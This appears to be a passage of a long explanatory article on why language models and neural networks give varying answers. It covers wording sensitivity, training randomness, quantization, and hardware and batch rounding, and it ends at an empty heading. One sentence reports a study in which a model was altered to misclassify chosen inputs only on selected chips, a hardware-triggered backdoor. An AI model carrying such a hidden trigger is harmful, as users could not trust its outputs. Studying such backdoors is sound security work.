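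Models also tend to reason for longer when the answer is less certain. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models judged how likely one everyday event was, given another. Gemini 3 reasoned for longer on the questions that people disagreed about more, with a correlation of 0.50, and most other models showed the same pattern more weakly.

A model that expresses doubt can still mislead its readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models attach higher probabilities than people do to expressions such as "unlikely". If a model says "side effects are unlikely" and means a 30% chance, a patient who takes the word to mean 15% will underestimate the risk. Asking models to explain their ratings made each model more consistent but didn't bring its ratings closer to people's.

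Schneier and Sanders were therefore right that users can't judge an answer by its tone. Their stronger claim, that a model is just as confident when it's wrong, doesn't fit the evidence from inside the network, but most users never see that evidence.

### How much does wording still matter?

Schneier and Sanders compare models' sensitivity to wording with opinion polls, where phrasing can strongly affect people's answers. But rephrasing may also change a model's answer to a question of fact or arithmetic, where it shouldn't matter. Zhou and colleagues asked each of their questions in 15 natural phrasings. Models with further training were more stable than those without it, but at every level of difficulty, the results for some questions still depended on the phrasing.

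*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measures how often models follow ten slightly different versions of the same instruction. For instructions about the number of words in a reply, GPT-5 followed 96% of the standard versions and all ten versions 88% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83% and 40%. If failures were independent and equally likely on every version, GPT-5 would follow all ten only 66% of the time (0.96^10) and Qwen3-32B only 16%. The failures must therefore be concentrated on certain instructions.

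In the most recent study, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues asked models 20 short factual questions, each in a neutral version and two versions with an irrelevant addition. For instance, a user asking whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker adds that they hope the answer is yes, or that they hope it is no. Other additions offer a tip or make a threat. The team collected 20 replies to each version, and another language model checked whether any of the 60 replies to each question contradicted each other. All 16 mainstream models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half of them did so on all 20.

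This is good evidence that flattery, threats and similar details no longer easily change answers to simple factual questions. But the questions were deliberately short and clear, so the result doesn't extend to long or ambiguous tasks. A model that gives consistent answers could also be consistently wrong.

Some kinds of extra training can make a model's descriptions of itself inconsistent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took the same position every time researchers asked it to describe itself. After training on examples of insecure computer code, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 replies. Another version, trained on answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?" A person who adopted a false identity would be unlikely to make that mistake. These errors are machine-specific in both senses, since they are foreign to people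 and occur only in models with that training.

### Systematic and random errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a different problem from one that gives a new wrong answer on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by running models at least 30 times on each question. They divided the error as follows:

error = bias² + variance.

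Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from the typical one. Variance divided by total error is the share of the error that is random. Here the randomness came from deliberate sampling and, in some tests, from changing the examples in the prompt.

The random share was higher on questions that made models reason longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning had a clearly higher random share than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a lower random share on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their random share was the same or higher.

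Graham and colleagues dispute the finding about size. For multiple-choice questions, they show that the random share of the error on one question is roughly

(1 − share of runs giving the most common answer) / (1 − share of runs giving the correct answer).

If a model is right in 8 of 9 runs, the correct answer is the most common one, so the random share is 1, the maximum. If it gives the same wrong answer in 8 of 9 runs and the correct one in the other, the random share is 0.125. This makes sense as a description of the errors alone, because a model that is usually right can only go wrong by departing from its usual answer. But the random share is a poor measure of how erratic the model is overall.

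The random share of a model's errors can rise even as the model becomes more consistent. For example, a small model might always give the same wrong answer to each of 40 questions out of 100 and be right 80% of the time on the other 60. It would average 52 errors per 100 questions, of which 12, or 23%, are random. A larger model might always give the same wrong answer to each of only 10 questions and be right 90% of the time on the other 90. It would average 19 errors, of which 9, or 47%, are random, although it departs from its usual answer only 9 times per 100 questions, compared with 12 for the small model.

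Graham and colleagues repeated the measurements on three model families with four other statistics, such as how often two runs disagree. On the hardest questions, all four statistics fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. These results seriously weaken the case that larger models are more erratic, but they don't obviously explain the result for reasoning length, since the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

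Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same.

### How closely do models match people's answers?

Most of these studies count right and wrong answers. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole pattern of models' answers with people's in 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers. The experiments cover everyday reasoning, such as who is to blame for an accident or what someone wants. Fifty models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, got the same instructions and materials as the human participants.

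For each experiment, the researchers calculated R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and a model's. An R² of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in line with each other. To get a human baseline, the researchers split the participants into two halves, compared the halves, and corrected for the smaller group size.

| Material | Best model | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
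| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models matched people better, but progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics, science and coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. Flaws in the converted experiments don't seem to explain the gap. When 521 new participants took 15 of the converted experiments, their answers had an R² of 0.84 with the original participants' answers, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

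A model can have a low R² without making mistakes. Many of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer. On others, a model could differ from people by being right more often. Wu and colleagues argue against this second explanation because people averaged 79% and Gemini 73% in the 11 experiments, out of 258, that reported accuracy. Gemini's answers also resembled people's more closely in experiments where it did better relative to them. But 11 experiments are too few to rule the explanation out.

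### Mistakes that models share with people

Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. But the argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. Psychologists call this error belief bias. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Dasgupta and colleagues, which found that content affects language models' reasoning in human-like ways. They also cite a 2023 paper by Hagendorff and colleagues, which found that human-like reasoning biases appeared in language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT.

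Human text could teach a model this bias in two ways. It contains many bad arguments for true conclusions, and a model learns to write similar ones. It also contains "roses are flowers" far more often than "dogs are flowers", so a model that favours likely strings will favour the believable conclusion whatever the premises are. The same tendency made GPT-4 turn a cipher into a sentence about the apocalypse, but here it would produce a mistake that people also make. Schneier and Sanders suggest a similar overlap when models answer a question about a more exotic place with a familiar name such as "America", since people also tend to give the first example that comes to mind.

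*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and models on everyday reasoning problems. Across problem types, the accuracy of Google's gemma-4-12b had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. Word frequency didn't fully explain this similarity, so it must involve more than a shared preference for familiar phrases. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people, at 90% and 87%, but their answers resembled people's less closely. This fits the weakening link in mathematics between which problems are hard for people and which are hard for models, and it's a reason to doubt that the eleven experiments in CogGym are conclusive.

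People and models find similar sentences hard to understand. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of difficult sentence by how often readers misunderstood them. The rankings for people and for o4-mini had a correlation of 0.93. The main difference was that models had more trouble than expected with garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation at first. In "The old man the boat", for example, readers first take "man" for a noun, but it is a verb.

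People and language models can get similar scores while making different mistakes. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), participants had to gather evidence and then draw a conclusion from it. People and reasoning models succeeded about equally often. People chose what evidence to gather almost perfectly and lost accuracy mainly when they drew the conclusion. The models chose evidence poorly but drew nearly perfect conclusions from what they had. Extended reasoning reduced the accuracy the models lost in drawing conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the accuracy they lost in gathering evidence by only 3.0.

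## Why do two networks trained the same way make different errors?

Two networks with the same design, training data and code can reach similar scores while making different mistakes, just as people and language models can. Each network gets some items wrong that the other gets right, and these errors are machine-specific in the narrower sense of being specific to one trained network.

Training involves several random choices. The weights start at random values, and the program shuffles the training examples and often alters them at random, for instance by mirroring or cropping photographs. Many networks also use dropout, which randomly switches off some units at each update. Setting the random seed fixes all these choices, but it doesn't fix the rounding, which depends on the order in which a graphics chip happens to add numbers.

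*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) varied these sources one at a time, training 100 image networks on CIFAR-10 for each. All the networks were about 90% accurate. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights gave different labels to 10.7% of the test pictures. The figure was 10.6% when only the data order varied, 10.5% when only the rounding varied, and 10.7% when everything varied. The pattern was similar for small language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), where the standard deviation of the loss across models was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

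### How a tiny difference grows

A difference as small as a rounding error can change a trained network as much as a completely new set of starting weights, because training amplifies very small differences. Summers and Dinneen trained a network twice, identically except for one weight, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, both networks were about 90% accurate. When the researchers repeated this with other weights, the finished networks varied about as much as networks trained with different random seeds.

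Differences can grow because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Take a network with a single weight w and a loss of (w² − 1)²/4, which is zero at both w = 1 and w = −1. If each update moves w downhill by a tenth of the slope, then

new w = w + 0.1 × (w − w³).

One copy starts a billionth above zero and another a billionth below. Each update multiplies the gap between them by about 1.1, so after 100 updates they are still only 0.00003 apart. After about 230 updates, one is close to 1 and the other is close to −1. These are different solutions, and both have almost no loss.

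In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) report that real networks don't follow this exponential growth. They copied a network at various points in training, changed one copy slightly, and finished training both with the same random choices. To check whether the copies had found the same solution, they averaged the two copies' weights in various proportions. The mixtures had a higher loss than either network, which suggests that the solutions were different. At the start of training, changing one weight was enough to cause this. By 0.5% of the way through, the same small changes had much less effect, and after half the training only very large changes had any.

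Summers and Dinneen found that randomness introduced a tenth of the way through training still produced nearly the full variation in accuracy. This is compatible with the result from Kwok and colleagues, because they made a single change, while Summers and Dinneen kept adding randomness.

Networks already trained on a large dataset are far more stable during fine-tuning, when developers train them further for a particular task. But for some tasks, the language model BERT was least stable after its longest initial training, and Kwok and colleagues saw a similar loss of stability in OLMo, a newer language model.

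### Same accuracy, different errors

Suppose two networks are each 95% accurate on the same 1,000 items, so each gets 50 wrong. If they give the same wrong answers to the same 50 items, they never disagree. If they never get the same item wrong, they disagree on 100 items, or 10%. If their errors are unrelated, they would both get only two or three items wrong by chance, and would disagree on about 9.5% of items.

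The CIFAR-10 networks were in between. Each had an error rate of 10%, so two networks with unrelated errors would disagree on at least 18% of the pictures. They disagreed on only 10.7%, so although retraining changed many of the errors, each network must also have misclassified at least 46% of the pictures the other got wrong.

Two networks trained the same way can score differently on a test set even if neither is better. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) argues that accuracy varies between runs mainly because test sets are finite, and that the networks would score almost the same on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. If some pictures are borderline, a run gets each of them right or wrong more or less by luck.

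Summers and Dinneen's figures fit this well. If a run gets a picture right with probability p, two runs differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single run's result. If luck on one picture is independent of luck on another, a disagreement of 10.7% on 10,000 test pictures should give accuracy a standard deviation of about

√(0.107 / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.0023,

or 0.23 percentage points. The measured values were between 0.21 and 0.26. A network that scores 0.3 points higher than its twin has probably just been luckier with borderline pictures. There are exceptions, though. The 2023 paper found that some runs of BERT-Large, a language model, really were better than others.

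### Underspecification

Two networks that do equally well on ordinary test pictures may perform differently on other kinds of picture. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe training as underspecified when many different sets of weights do equally well on the usual test. The data then don't determine which features a network uses, so the choice can depend on the random seed. Shortcuts, such as using the grass behind a cow to identify it, are a different problem because they help every network during training.

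The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds. It also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million photographs. It then ran "stress tests" on all the copies, using altered or unusual pictures. The table gives average accuracy, followed by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
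| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Strongly altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings and positions) | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Some copies of ResNet-50 must have been better than others at recognising pixelated objects, because their accuracy varied too much to be explained by luck with borderline pictures. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 pictures, so at an accuracy of 19.7%, independent luck on each picture would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 percentage points. The measured standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 13 times as large. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted which copies would do better on pixelated ones.

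Two copies of ResNet-50 also gave different labels to 16.0% of ordinary pictures and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures. Two copies of BiT disagreed on 6.4% and 25.3%, so a larger network and more data reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera test had 287 images, but its small size doesn't easily explain the extra variation. A clinic with such a camera could get a better or worse system depending on the seed.

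### Repeated runs of language models

Repeating training runs takes a lot of compute, so most of the evidence about language models comes from small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on which multiple-choice option to choose, right or wrong, settled at a kappa of only about 0.5. Two of the 410-million-weight runs were clear outliers, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training.

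Larger models trained the same way may agree more with each other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models' next-token predictions grow similar early in training and then diverge. The predictions later slowly converge again, more quickly in larger models and not at all in smaller ones. The models agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words, which usually carry the facts in an answer.

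Large models trained the same way can still perform differently. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly in test accuracy even when only their starting weights differed. Similar average scores can also hide differences on individual tests. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three versions of a 1.6-billion-weight model that shared the first 90% of their training and saw different data in the last 10%. Their average scores across ten tests were 55.5%, 55.6% and 55.7%, but their scores on one common-sense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%.

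Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. None of these experiments covers a frontier model. The largest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention has ten models with 7 billion weights each, and its makers haven't released them.

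### The chip used for training

Two training runs with the same random seed can produce identical networks if the hardware always adds numbers in the same order. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports identical networks from runs on a CPU. On a GPU, with everything else held constant, the weights diverged within 100 updates.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured how differences in rounding affect a trained ResNet-50. They trained the network several times on NVIDIA V100 chips with all seeds fixed, so that only rounding could vary. Pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 14.68% of ImageNet test pictures. When the researchers instead made the rounding repeatable and varied the seeds, pairs disagreed on 14.89%. Average accuracy was 76.60% in the first case and 76.61% in the second, so accuracy alone would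 not reveal any difference.

The amount of variation depended on the type of chip. In tests with a smaller network, V100s produced more disagreement from rounding than the other GPUs, possibly because they do more calculations in parallel. Training on Google's TPUs produced identical networks when the seeds were fixed, because TPUs calculate in a set order. But even on a TPU, shuffling the data changed the order of addition. The trained networks still disagreed when the researchers processed the whole training set in a single batch, where the order of the data should have made no mathematical difference.

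Error rates varied most between training runs for rare groups. In a collection of celebrity photographs, only 0.8% showed men with the feature that the network had to detect. The rate at which networks missed the feature varied 4.6 times as much between runs for men as it did overall.

The settings that make GPU training repeatable also slow it down. Training took between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long for ten widely used networks, and up to 7.5 times as long for a test network with large filters. The settings also guarantee the same result only on one type of chip. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used them on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software and seed. Repeat runs on the same type were identical. Networks trained on different types performed similarly overall but had different weights and predictions.

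Srivastava and colleagues found a way to remove the difference. One computer calculated with extra digits, rounded each intermediate result and recorded which way it rounded when the choice was close. A second computer with another type of GPU followed that record and produced exactly the same weights. It had to correct only about 20 to 25 of the hundreds of millions of roundings in each update, but without those corrections the networks drifted further apart as training went on. This is strong evidence that rounding caused the divergence, at least for the two fairly small networks in the study.

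### When an update breaks what used to work

Replacing a model with a newer version can introduce errors even when the newer version is better on average. Suppose the old version gets 950 of 1,000 items right and the new one gets 960. The update might fix 10 errors and introduce none, or it might fix 40 and introduce 30 new ones. The accuracy is the same either way, but in the second case, users who relied on those 30 answers will find that the update has made things worse.

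When a model update turns a right answer wrong, researchers call it a negative flip. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates that improved accuracy less. On one multiple-choice test, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.7% to 72.9%, with a negative flip rate of 10.3%. On another, moving from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy from 69.8% to 78.0%, with a rate of 3.1%. Training the new Llama version to stay compatible with the old one reduced its negative flip rate by about 40%, but the same method slightly raised Phi's.

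*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available while a model is running can predict which correct answers will become wrong after an update, and found none that works for every update.

### Compression

A network's answers can also change without further training. Developers often store a finished network's weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, which is called quantization. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, for example, so this rounds most weights to the nearest available value.

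For example, if each answer's score is the sum of two weights, compression that rounds every weight to one decimal place can change the network's answer.

| | Original weights | Original score | Rounded weights | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.34 and 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Answer B | 0.26 and 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.8 |

Rounding changed no weight by more than 0.04, but B now wins. If A had started with a large lead, the same rounding would not have changed the answer.

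Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six compression methods on language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of change nearly cancelled out, which seems odd because there are usually more right answers to lose, and a changed wrong answer on a four-option question has only about a one-in-three chance of being right.

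Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so those answers change more often when a model is compressed. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, 5.0% of the original model's right answers on a general knowledge test changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the original model had got 650 of 1,000 questions right, about 32 right answers would become wrong. About 46 wrong answers would change, and at least 15 of them would become right. Accuracy would fall by at most 1.7 percentage points, even though at least 47 answers had switched between right and wrong.

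In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (November 2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland reported a larger test of Clef, a Cloudflare model with 27 billion weights that chooses from a fixed list of answers. They compared compressed versions of Clef with the original on 31,275 questions.

| Compressed version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to a different wrong answer | Net change in right answers |
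|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

The Q4_K_M version takes up 16.6 gigabytes instead of about 54. It answered 1,000 questions differently from the original but got only six fewer right. Compression did not cause every change in the table, because the compressed versions also ran on different software from the original. Changing only the software altered about 155 answers, which is a large share of the 264 changes in the Q8_0 version but a small share of the changes in either 4-bit version.

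Most of the changes were on questions where the original model was unsure. It gave its chosen answer a probability below 0.7 on 17.7% of the questions, and these accounted for 89% of the changes in the Q4_K_M version. On the 19,233 questions where its probability was at least 0.9, the Q4_K_M version changed four answers and the NVFP4 version changed 28. The study covers two models from one family on one type of chip, so the exact rates may not apply to other models or chips.

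Compressing a model can make an answer easier to reverse later, even if the answer doesn't change at first. *Before the Flip* (2026) compressed models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. For one of them, LLaVA, only 265 of 9,000 answers changed, but the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" shifted even where the answer stayed the same. If that gap shrinks, a later change in software or hardware is more likely to reverse the answer.

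## Why can the same trained network answer differently on different hardware?

Compression can change a network's answers by changing its weights, but the answers can also change when the weights stay the same and the only difference is the chip or the number of other requests it is processing. These differences are machine-specific in the narrower sense of belonging to one type of machine or one run. They come from rounding and, unlike compiler faults and silent data corruption, occur when the chip and software are working correctly.

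### How rounding can pick the winner

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Answer A's score is the sum of 1.00 and four small numbers, each 0.004, and answer B's score is 1.01. If the computer adds the small numbers to 1.00 one at a time, the first step gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00. The same happens with the other three, so A ends with 1.00 and B wins. If it adds the small numbers together first, it gets 0.016. Adding that to 1.00 gives 1.016, which rounds to 1.02, so A wins. A's exact score is 1.016, so A should win, but both calculations followed the computer's rules.

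*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) lists how many binary digits chips keep in each number format. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, keeps eight, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24, so its next number after 1 is about 1.0000001. Extra digits reduce rounding error but don't eliminate it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example, in which eight numbers with an exact sum of zero produced 102 different totals when a program added them in 10,000 random orders.

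In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) took a 100 by 100 table of numbers, all equal to 0.01, and used a matrix multiplication to add up their squares. The exact total is 1, but an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

To allow for such differences, Möller and colleagues write a network's answer as

F(x; h) = the answer with the highest logit when the network runs on input x and hardware h.

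F(x; A100) and F(x; H100) are usually the same answer. They can differ when the top two logits are so close that rounding determines which is higher, as it did for A and B. A trained network is therefore a family of almost identical functions, one for each type of hardware.

### What sets the order of addition

A chip runs a network through small programs called kernels, each of which does one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and pick one that should be fast for the chip and the size of the calculation. Cooper and colleagues used a tuning program to search for the fastest settings on three types of NVIDIA chip. It chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 calculation sizes. Repeating the search on a single chip changed the choice for one of the nine sizes, because some settings were almost equally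 fast and the timings varied slightly.

NVIDIA's own library also uses different kernels on different chips. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test calculations with it in 32-bit arithmetic, and none produced identical results on all three chips. Where two chips disagreed, 88% to 99% of the numbers in the result differed, but by at most about five millionths of the result's overall scale.

Kernels differ partly in how they split long sums. A GPU has many cores that work at the same time, and if one core added 1,000 terms alone, the others might be idle. A kernel may therefore give four cores 250 terms each and then add the four partial sums. Using eight cores with 125 terms each groups the additions differently and may change the rounding. If a model runs on several chips, the chips must also add their partial results.

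The order of addition can differ between chips even inside a single instruction. NVIDIA chips do most of their multiplication in special matrix units, and the company doesn't document exactly how these units add. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked it out in *Hawkeye* by feeding the units carefully chosen numbers. For one 16-bit format, the A100's generation adds the first eight products to the running total and then adds the next eight. The H100's generation adds all 16 at once, keeping one more binary digit. Both cut off the digits that don't fit instead of rounding to the nearest number.

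Khattak and Mikaitis examined matrix units from the V100 to the recent B200 and found that they don't follow IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. As a result, two generations of chip can give different results for the same matrix instruction. Following the standard would require extra circuits to round after every step, which may not be worthwhile for AI because it tolerates small errors.

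The number of requests also affects rounding. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, because this is much more efficient. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can do whole sums, but with a small batch the kernel may have to split them. The rounding for the same request can therefore differ depending on how many other requests are in the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes the state of the batch in its formula for a model's output. In the notation above, the answer would then be F(x; h, b), where b is the batch.

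### Racing threads or a busy server?

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the GPU programs (kernels) that run a finished language model normally add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which thread finishes first. When the team multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical down to the last digit. The lab disputes the common explanation that a model's answers change because a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and adds their results in whatever order they finish. Some GPU programs do add numbers this way, including a routine that is common in training.

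The team attributes the different answers to changes in the server's load. When the load changes, the batch size changes too, which alters the order in which numbers are added. A server that received the same set of requests twice would give the same replies, but each user sends only one of those requests and can't see or control the others. Servers without GPUs have the same problem.

To test this, the team asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed in how they named Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference wasn't an error.

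The team then switched to kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size, a property called batch invariance, and all 1,000 replies were identical. Since ordinary kernels also give repeatable results when the batch stays the same, this is strong evidence that load caused the variation. Load doesn't explain differences between types of chip, which can remain even if the batch never changes.

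Changing the batch doesn't always change the reply. Verma ran one prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 gave a different reply, and the difference began at token 58.

Xin and colleagues measured how often load matters on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They ran two models at three levels of load, from eight requests at a time to all the problems at once:

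| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 | 484 |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Range of accuracy | 93.7% to 94.0% | 94.6% to 94.9% |

Load changed the text for a large share of the problems, but it changed the final answer for only 2.5% of them with the first model and 1.2% with the second.

### From a near-tie to a different solution

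In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a small rounding difference led one run to choose "know" and another to choose "have". The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "know" led by ln(49.75 / 43.91), or about 0.125, in the first run. In the second, "have" led by only 0.0002. Rounding had therefore moved the gap by about 0.125. Adjacent bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, storing one of them a single step higher or lower would have been enough to change the word chosen.

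The other likely tokens were "need", "'m" and "'ve", so the model was probably completing a sentence that began with "I". It might recall a theorem after "I know", but list the equations in the problem after "I have". The rounding difference may therefore lead to different methods in the two runs, and to a mistake in only one of them.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests first one at a time and then on a busy server. Most pairs of replies began with hundreds of identical tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first different token, however, most pairs immediately differed again.

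Cooper and colleagues explain how often this should happen. Moving to another chip changes a token only if it reverses the order of the top two logits, which requires a shift larger than the gap between them. Of the gaps they measured at 2.6 million tokens, about 1% were smaller than 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was smaller than 0.001. With bfloat16, switching chips typically shifted the gap by 0.063. Most gaps were therefore too large for the switch to change the token, but a long reply contains many chances for a change.

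If each token has a probability p of changing, the probability that a reply of L tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.001, a reply of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of changing, while one of 5,000 tokens has a 99% chance. The formula simplifies by treating tokens as independent, but its predicted rates were typically only about 1.5 times the measured ones. The effect of length helps explain why reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer, are so sensitive to hardware. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens in these models' replies are often very close in probability.

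Rounding normally affects inputs more or less at random, but Möller and colleagues showed that someone can alter a model so that it misclassifies chosen inputs only on selected chips.

### How much accuracy can change

Yuan and colleagues found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model with 7 billion weights, varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 configurations. They tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The configurations combined two types of chip (the L40S and the A100), two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The length of the model's reply to each problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

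Across the 12 configurations, the model's scores on the 30 problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, so the best and worst scores must have differed by at least six problems, or 20 points. Changing the hardware settings varied the score about as much as luck alone would if the model had an even chance of solving each problem, which would give a standard deviation of about 9.1 points.

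The next table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, for all four models on AIME and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Model | AIME, bfloat16 | AIME, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
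| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The variation was much smaller on the larger test, and it almost disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. The 9-point figure therefore shows that small tests and long replies can produce large variation, but other models won't necessarily vary as much. All four models are also small by current standards. Xin and colleagues' 70-billion-weight model varied by only 0.3 points, although it was solving much easier problems.

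Averaging over more attempts also reduces the variation between configurations. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and gave the first model 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the standard deviation across six configurations was 1.7 points. With 64 attempts, it was 0.4 points.

Individual answers can also change while the average score stays stable in other kinds of language model. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. When the chip or the number format changed, 0.5% to 2.5% of answers to questions switched between right and wrong, as did 3% to 10% of answers to programming tasks.

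Small rounding differences can do more serious damage during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a training program adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. The training program recalculates the probability of each token, often with different kernels from those that generated the text. In one of Xin and colleagues' tests, a model's average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 over about 200 training steps, and its AIME accuracy fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. When both programs produced identical numbers, training remained stable. The researchers had chosen a training recipe already known to collapse, so this won't happen in every run. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and found that a mathematical correction for the mismatch also prevented it.

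### What it takes to get the same answer every time

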